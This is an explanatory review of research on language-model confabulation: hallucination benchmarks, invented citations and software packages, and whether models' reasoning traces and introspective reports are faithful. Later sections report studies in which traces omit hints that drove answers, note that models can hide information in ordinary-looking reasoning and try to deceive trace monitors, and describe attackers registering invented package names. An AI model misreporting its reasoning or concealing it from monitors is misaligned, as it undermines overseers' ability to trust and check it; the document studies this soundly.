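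Semantic entropy did hardly better than chance on these questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. This is not very surprising, because a model can give the same unsupported answer ten times to a question that has no answer. In their work on the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their results therefore don't directly explain why a model invents a person's birthday, since that question has a correct answer that the model never learned.

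### Carrying, reporting and acting

The best-supported claim is that networks carry a signal of ignorance. Researchers have found one in several families of models, and changing it changes whether the model answers. But the signal might only measure how hard or obscure a question is for anyone, rather than what this particular model lacks. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the signal. However, the models' predictions of success also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, which makes the same question answerable without making it any less obscure.

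Reporting is less reliable, and it can fail in a model that acts on the signal. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various names, and to reply yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although it sometimes declined to answer questions about such names. Turning up the unknown-name feature on familiar names made "yes" less likely, so the answer does draw on the signal, but only weakly. The high correlations for reasoning-trained models show that reports can be much better than this. They don't show that the reports come from the same internal signal, since a model could also estimate its chances from how hard the question looks. (Whether models can accurately report their reasoning is a separate question.)

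Models fall short most clearly in acting on the signal. The experiments on Gemma and Claude show that the signal does cause them to decline some questions. But the assistants in Nguyen and colleagues' study answered many questions even when their internal signals indicated doubt. Training that rewards guessing would produce this pattern even in a network with a good signal.

The confabulation claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about what the network contains. In many cases the network registers that something is missing, but the model still answers confidently. The claim is closest to the truth when that signal is mistaken, as with the half-familiar politician, whose name the network registers as known. It is also partly right when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time, although the model then has no gap to fill.

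## How often current models make things up

No single figure describes how often language models make things up. On LongFact, a test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family can have a rate as low as about 1% without searching the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and reports an average rate of 65% for GPT-5 with reasoning on its own, harder test.

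Models make far fewer errors about subjects that many web pages cover than about obscure ones. They also do better when the prompt contains the answer or when they can search for it. Some researchers ask models about things that don't exist, so that any description is false. Researchers disagree about how to score "I don't know". Most tests give it no points, but *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one point for admitting that it doesn't recognise a subject, up to three for getting three facts about it right, and none for describing something else.

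### Two rankings from the same answers

Some of the most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. If a model gives W wrong answers and P partly right ones, and leaves N questions unanswered, its hallucination rate is

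$$\frac{W}{W+P+N}$$

Right answers don't appear in this formula, so the rate is a share of the questions the model missed. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The rounded scores from October and November 2026 imply the following:

| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
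| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning) | 58% | 4–5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 overall, but it has a higher hallucination rate because it guessed at a larger share of the questions it missed. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The chance of getting a false answer is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. A model that knew 99 answers out of 100 and guessed wrongly at the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its answers were false.

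News reports can confuse the two. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates at 4.2% "on factual questions", but 4.2% is the share of its misses that were wrong answers rather than declined questions. Voss also says that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions.

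Developers have improved their net scores in different ways. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's progress seems to come mainly from models that know more. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record score of an earlier model, Fable 5, to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor by 7 points even though it answered more often when unsure. This pushed its hallucination rate up 14 points to 50%.

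Google's recent models decline to answer more often. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. Argon got 50% of the questions right and about 8% wrong, while Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong. The scores are close only because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. If it subtracted three times as much, Argon would score about 26 and Astra about 6.

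Even the choice of questions can change a model's hallucination rate severalfold. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions from its test, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or faulty. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, while Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. One possible reason is that a cautious model makes few real errors, so faulty questions account for a larger part of its rate.

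### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming to test models in realistic conversations. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited source and read its full text where possible. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. For programming, it counted answers that used packages or functions that don't exist.

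A citation can be real and still not support the claim. One answer cited the actual paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
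| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 56% | 90% | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |

These figures count a true claim as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, so they are not rates of false statements. A model without search also has to cite everything from memory, which few experts could do well. The judge made mistakes too. It agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Within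 a family, stronger models had lower hallucination rates. Without reasoning, the rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2.

In the domains that required citations, error rates also rose from one turn of a conversation to the next, partly because models reused their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. Error rates fell over the course of programming conversations, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as how to fix a particular function.

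### Things that don't exist

Checking a long answer against its sources is slow and error-prone. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking models about things that don't exist. They took apart real terms and names, recombined the pieces and discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This left 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". Any response other than abstaining counts as a hallucination.

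They tested 23 models, most of them small. The table shows how often some of them hallucinated about invented terms, depending on the question:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
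| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |

Every model in the table did better when asked whether a term exists than when asked what it means. Asking what a term means implies that it has a meaning, and the models often answered as if it did. Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recognised invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but it made up meanings for 42% of them when asked what they meant.

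Larger models did not always invent less. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model invented meanings for 51% of the terms, about twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model also declined more questions about real things, so some of its advantage came from declining more often in general. Abstentions can also contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 and found false information in 11. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly reported no knowledge of a "Delta Air train crash", then described another incident that was also invented.

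Fan and colleagues found that leading models tended to decline questions about invented works and to guess at answers about obscure real ones. The short questions covered made-up artworks and papers, real artworks by little-known artists, and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. This fits the earlier example of the half-familiar politician, whose name a model recognises but whose date of birth it has not learned.

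Jung and Gonen, by contrast, say that invented terms can stand in for rare ones, because models that abstain more on invented terms also tend to abstain more on rare ones (correlation 0.78). The two findings are compatible, since the two rates can be correlated without being equal. A test with only invented names could therefore rank models sensibly and still underestimate how often they make up facts about obscure real subjects.

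### Invented software packages

Invented names can do direct harm in programming. Code from a model often comes with instructions to install a package, a ready-made piece of software from a public registry. If the package doesn't exist, an attacker can register its name and fill it with malware, which people will then install if they follow the instructions.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a 2024 study of this risk with the same prompts and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models produced 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best commercial models have not improved on this measure. Open models have improved, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.80% for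 DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study.

The comparison puts the 2026 models at a slight disadvantage, though, because GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku are small, cheap models, and Churilov ran the first with minimal reasoning and the second with none. The rate also depends on who wrote the prompts. For questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow, 2% to 3% of the packages were invented, compared with about 5% for questions written by a language model.

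GPT-5.4-mini also moves from last place to first if the ranking uses the share of answers that contain an invented package. Its rate on that measure is 2.15%, below Haiku's 2.34%, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

Churilov's corrections show how easily a tester can overcount. Earlier versions of the study used out-of-date package lists and counted some correct code as wrong, because a package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

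The danger to users is real but so far modest. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several products. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, and publishing a list of them made no detectable difference. But at least 23 of the names models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed.

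### Small worlds with known answers

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on small worlds in which a program tracks every fact. In one, the model reads descriptions of rooms with objects, doors, fires and floods. In another, it answers questions about chess positions. In the third, it reads records, tens of thousands of characters long, of an AI agent working on a Linux computer. The paper counts any answer that contradicts the world as a hallucination, including mistakes most people would call bad reasoning.

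| Model | Rooms | Chess | Linux records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

When the answer was directly visible, GPT-5.5 was wrong less than 1% of the time in all three worlds. When it had to predict what would happen next in the rooms, it was wrong 25% of the time. Models also relied too much on written notices. In one level, Opus 4.6 made more mistakes when a notice board showed the correct rules (42%) than when there was no board (28%).

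Some questions about the Linux records had no answer, and the correct reply was "can't tell". GPT-5.5 and o3 each gave a definite answer to 23% of these questions, although they almost never did so when asked about the rooms. Missing information is evidently harder to recognise in a long, messy record than in a short description.

### Whether reasoning helps

The worry that reasoning makes hallucination worse dates to April 2025, when OpenAI reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures. That was about twice the rate of the older o1. OpenAI attributed the increase to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. It has since replaced both models, so these figures don't describe current ones. Also in 2025, Polina Kirichenko and co-authors tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question in AbstentionBench and found that reasoning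 training made models worse at abstaining.

Jung and Gonen reach a similar conclusion, but from weaker evidence. The reasoning-trained models in their main comparison, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, invented meanings more often than most of the others. But the models without reasoning training come from different developers, so other differences in training could explain the result. Gemma 3 12B, which is not reasoning-trained, did worse than both on every type of question.

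Changing how much a single model reasons is more informative. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS from low to medium reasoning, it hallucinated less on every type of question. Some of this may be an artefact, because the model often ran out of tokens at the higher setting and the rates leave out unfinished answers. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% at the medium setting and 26% at the high one. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. On Artificial Analysis's test, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high.

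Liu and colleagues found that reasoning lowered error rates on some tasks and raised them on others. In chess, it cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48% to 0.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 40% to 20%. On the Linux records, Sonnet's error rate fell from 21% with no reasoning to 14% with the most reasoning. But when Sonnet and Opus had to predict what would happen next in the rooms, reasoning raised their error rates by 4 to 5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events.

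Much of this disagreement probably comes from the kind of question asked. A chess position contains all the information needed to answer a question about it, so a model can find the answer by working through the moves. The models without reasoning had only 256 tokens to do this, which exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that the network never learned, so on such questions it can help only if it leads the model to detect that it lacks the answer.

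The effect of reasoning on how often a model abstains varies between developers. On Fan and colleagues' short questions about obscure and invented things, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. A model can use its reasoning trace to check what it remembers, or to collect related facts until a guess looks plausible. Which of these it learns to do may depend on the reward during training. Reasoning training doesn't by itself make a model reckless or cautious. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning-trained, but on SimpleQA GPT-5-mini left more than half of the questions unanswered and o4-mini almost none.

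The experiments also test different things. AbstentionBench found an effect of reasoning training, which changes the network. Switching reasoning off in GPT-5.2 only stops it from writing a trace and leaves the effects of its training in place. Both findings could therefore be right. Training by reward could make a model more likely to answer, while a longer trace could help the same model catch some of its mistakes.

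Finally, a model often makes more claims when it reasons more, so its answers can contain more unsupported claims even if the rate falls. Opus 4.5's legal answers contained 1,184 claims for the judge to check at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. The share of unsupported claims fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but their number rose from about 547 to 651.

### What web search fixes

Models with search can answer almost all short factual questions correctly. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. Search also helps with invented terms. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often decline to answer questions about them, probably because the search finds nothing.

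Long answers with citations improve less. In Fan and colleagues' test, search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, from 60% to 30%, and lowered that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54% to 38%. For the research questions, they counted citations to the wrong or a nonexistent source separately from claims that the source didn't support:

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28% | 74% |
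| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7% | 30% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still went beyond what the source said. One reason is that many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may then see only the title and a short extract and fill in the rest. Opus cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers, which may explain why Opus made fewer unsupported claims.

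In two cases, search didn't lower the rate. GPT-5.2 with reasoning went from 34% to 36% in law, and Opus went from 26% to 29% in programming. These increases are small and may be due to chance, but search clearly had no large benefit.

The remaining errors are harder for a user to notice. Anyone can look up a paper and find that it doesn't exist, but they have to read a real paper to find that it doesn't support a claim. The two annotators who checked Fan and colleagues' judge needed about ten hours for some 120 claims. Search may also find little about rare subjects or in languages other than English, and some hospitals and government agencies can't allow it because of privacy or security.

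### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people who represent themselves have submitted court documents that cite cases invented by a language model. Several people, including the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, keep public lists of these incidents. According to Voss, one public tracker had identified 1,598 US incidents by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

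The eightfold increase doesn't show that models have become less reliable. Nobody counts how many filings people write with AI, so we can't calculate what share contain an invented citation. If the number of AI-written filings had grown tenfold while that share fell by a fifth, the count would still have risen eightfold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for such citations, so they probably catch more of them than before.

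The count is also too low by an unknown amount, because it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer removed before filing. In each case on the list, a model invented a citation and a person submitted it without looking it up. The total could therefore fall because lawyers became more careful, even if models invented citations as often as before.

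## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning is true

Nobody can look up the reason a model gives for its own answer, as a judge can look up a case it cites. Psychologists had the same difficulty with people, and got around it by influencing people's choices and comparing each person's explanation with the actual cause.

### People who explain what they did not see

The best-known cases are patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two halves, to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, then can't access what the right one sees. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes one of the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's experiments with such patients. The researchers showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to point to matching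 cards. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel to go with the snow.

When the researchers asked him why, his speaking hemisphere had no basis for explaining the shovel, because it had never seen the snow. *Creative brains* reports that he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop, rather than replying "I don't know". Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes a coherent story out of incomplete information.

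In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported similar errors in people with intact brains. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it mattered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, discusses this work alongside the evidence on language models.

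The two kinds of error may have different causes. *Reason and less* gives the example of an employer who picks the more attractive of two equally good candidates and sincerely cites qualifications. It warns that this error may be more different from split-brain confabulation than similar to it. The employer saw both faces, but the patient's speaking hemisphere never saw the snow. A language model could fail in either way. The cause of its answer might be unavailable when it writes the explanation, or available but left out.

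### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 by its two parallel routes. When they asked how it had got 95, it said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the one and then added the tens.

The school method of carrying is a correct way to add, but it is a false account of what the network did. The model's training text contains many explanations of carrying and none of the method its network had developed, so the model was likely to write about carrying.

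The model had given only the answer before the researchers asked for an explanation. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might have produced the answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the text a model writes before its answer from explanations it gives afterwards. Users often can't see the text written before the answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning traces, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI sometimes shows a cleaned-up summary instead.

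### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and co-authors adapted the psychologists' method to language models in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning generally justified those answers on other grounds.

In 2025, Chen and co-authors ran a similar test, using six kinds of hint, on two models that, unlike the earlier ones, had been trained to reason. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, reward training made models use hints more, but they still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

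In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning-trained models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a particular wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing the model if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 such switches. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched the traces for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to three other models.

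| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| A hidden label gives this as the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

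The two methods' results differ most for the professor, probably because the methods measure different things. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion and then gives other reasons for the same answer passes the phrase search, but Claude may judge that the answer doesn't depend on the professor. So nearly all the traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half attributed the answer to the professor's opinion.

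Claude judged that the models acknowledged 70% of the influential hints. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75%, almost twice the rate Chen and co-authors found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. We therefore can't use these rates to judge how honest reasoning traces are in general.

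Some traces may also have left out the hint because its content didn't influence the answer. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can change a model's answer, and Young didn't compare the hints with irrelevant text. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, when only 650 of about 6,000 answers changed. Some of those answers might have changed with irrelevant text too.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test and argues, using three small models, that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day, and a professor suggests Saturn. The model writes that giant planets spin fast and that Saturn's day lasts less than 11 hours, then answers Saturn, although Jupiter's day is shorter. The professor's suggestion may have made the model think of Saturn, and the facts about Saturn may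 then have led it to the answer. If so, the trace accurately describes part of the model's reasoning but omits the suggestion.

This is a fair objection to treating every omission as an invention, but it doesn't help someone reading the trace tell whether a professor's opinion affected the answer. Young also cites work by Arcuschin and co-authors, which found that reasoning is often unfaithful in natural settings, even without planted hints.

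People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but final answers are usually short, and a model can leave out the hint without any tendency to hide it.

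### Dots in place of words

A reasoning trace could list every influence on an answer without affecting the answer itself. It could also help produce the answer even if much of it is false. Researchers test whether a trace affects the answer by changing or replacing the trace.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced a model's written reasoning with a row of dots. They trained a small network of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when one adds each digit position separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For example, in the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The network could not learn longer versions of the task when it had to answer at once. With dots between the question and the answer, it reached 100% accuracy, and 94% on a related task.

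The dots help because the network computes a separate set of internal vectors for every token, even a meaningless one. At one dot it can add the first and second items, at another the first and third, and so on. The next layer can then check whether adding a third item brings any of those sums to zero.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. The network had to train on a mixture of dots and written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Ordinary worked solutions, in which each step depends on the previous one, didn't teach it to do this. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better on standard tests when given dots.

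Some larger models now benefit from dots without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. The reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5 improved from 31% to 46% with its written reasoning switched off. But a large Qwen model improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

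Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate results from the network's vectors at the dots, even though the text didn't show them. When they replaced those vectors with ones from a similar problem with a different intermediate value, the answer changed 35% of the time, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. This is good evidence that written steps can reflect the actual computation. But the problems were simple, and worked examples in the prompt had shown the model exactly which steps to write.

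### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested whether a trace has to make sense to be useful. The group trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find the shortest path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each solution, the training text listed the squares that a standard search algorithm had examined and the distances it had calculated. A program can check every line of such a trace, but it can't do the same for a trace written in English.

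Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Models trained on swapped traces, where each maze came with the trace of another maze, did about as well as the ones trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reward training then improved the solutions without making the traces more valid.

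The experiment refutes the argument that traces must be meaningful because they improve answers. It is weaker evidence about the traces of a leading model. The maze models were trained only on mazes, and nothing in the swapped training data connected a trace to its maze. A leading model was trained on a vast amount of text in which the steps of an argument support the conclusion, so it could have learned to use such steps.

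Kambhampati and colleagues also object to reading the word "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. They argue that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, and that its next step differs from the previous one only by the extra word. This argument is weak because the experiments with dots show that a network can compute results at one token and use them at later ones without writing them down. An "aha" could therefore follow from an error the network had just detected, though it would take experiments to find out whether it does.

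### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace matters. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer fell or rose. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

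$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a - a'| + |b - b'|\right)$$

Here a and a′ are the model's confidence with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and b and b′ are the corresponding values when the earlier steps are altered. If altering the step lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered, the score is (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25.

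On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning altering them changed the model's confidence by half a percentage point at most. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps barely lowered its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

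A low score doesn't prove that a step is false or that the model wrote it for show. If a trace states the same result twice, altering one copy may have no effect because the other is still there. A leading model may also solve many of these problems without a trace, so the share of low-scoring steps could be lower on harder problems. The result is more troubling for steps where a model checks its work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer.

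### When the steps have to be written

Defenders of reasoning traces reply that experiments on small or specially trained models may not apply to leading ones, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed. This is a good objection to the maze experiment, but a weaker one to the work of Zhao and colleagues, who tested models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Outsiders can't determine whether the findings apply to the leading commercial models while the companies keep the raw traces secret.

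A better reply is that a model can't solve some problems without writing down intermediate results. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations in a row before it writes the next token. Writing dots lets it perform more operations in parallel, but not more in a row. A written result goes back in at the first layer, so the model can build on it.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and describes a long series of swaps. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no network of this kind can track the ball through arbitrarily many swaps without writing down intermediate steps, even if it can write filler dots. The task is easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap. Those written positions then have to contain information the model needs, and a reader can check them.

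This doesn't guarantee that the trace is readable. William Merrill, a co-author of the experiment with dots, told Quanta Magazine: "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The model could record the ball's position in a private code, and Roger and Greenblatt have shown that models can hide information in ordinary-looking reasoning. But Emmons and co-authors, cited by Brauer and colleagues, found that models struggle to deceive someone monitoring the trace when the task requires written reasoning. A trace is therefore most trustworthy on problems the model couldn't solve without it, and least trustworthy on easy ones, where the model can reach the answer first and justify it afterward.

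### Asking a model about a planted concept

None of this shows whether a model can observe its own internal state. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting a state in Claude and asking about it. To find the internal pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the network's vector after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern, v, to the network's vector h while the model dealt with an unrelated prompt:

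$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one. It had to report the injection before it mentioned the injected word, because otherwise it might only have noticed that it was writing about bread for no apparent reason.

When researchers injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". If a researcher injected a concept in half the trials, and the model detected 20% of the injections and gave a false alarm in 1% of the other trials, a "yes" would be right about 95% of the time and a "no" about 55%. In one failed trial, where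 the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell what it meant to write. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense and then asked about it, and the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal state earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended on that state as well as on the text. Lindsey had planted that state, so the model used real internal evidence to claim an intention he had created.

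He warns that only the model's detection and naming of the concept count as verified. When the model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", it may be making that up.

### Detecting that something is there

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected.

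Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may correctly notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. Here the confabulation claim is right about the content of the model's report, but not about the detection. Some of the apparent detection may be a general willingness to agree, since injections also made Qwen more likely to agree to strange statements. At one setting it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

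Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that models may detect only that something is odd, not that anyone has altered their internal state. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but the network was left unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, the models couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude, and they conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models can't introspect.

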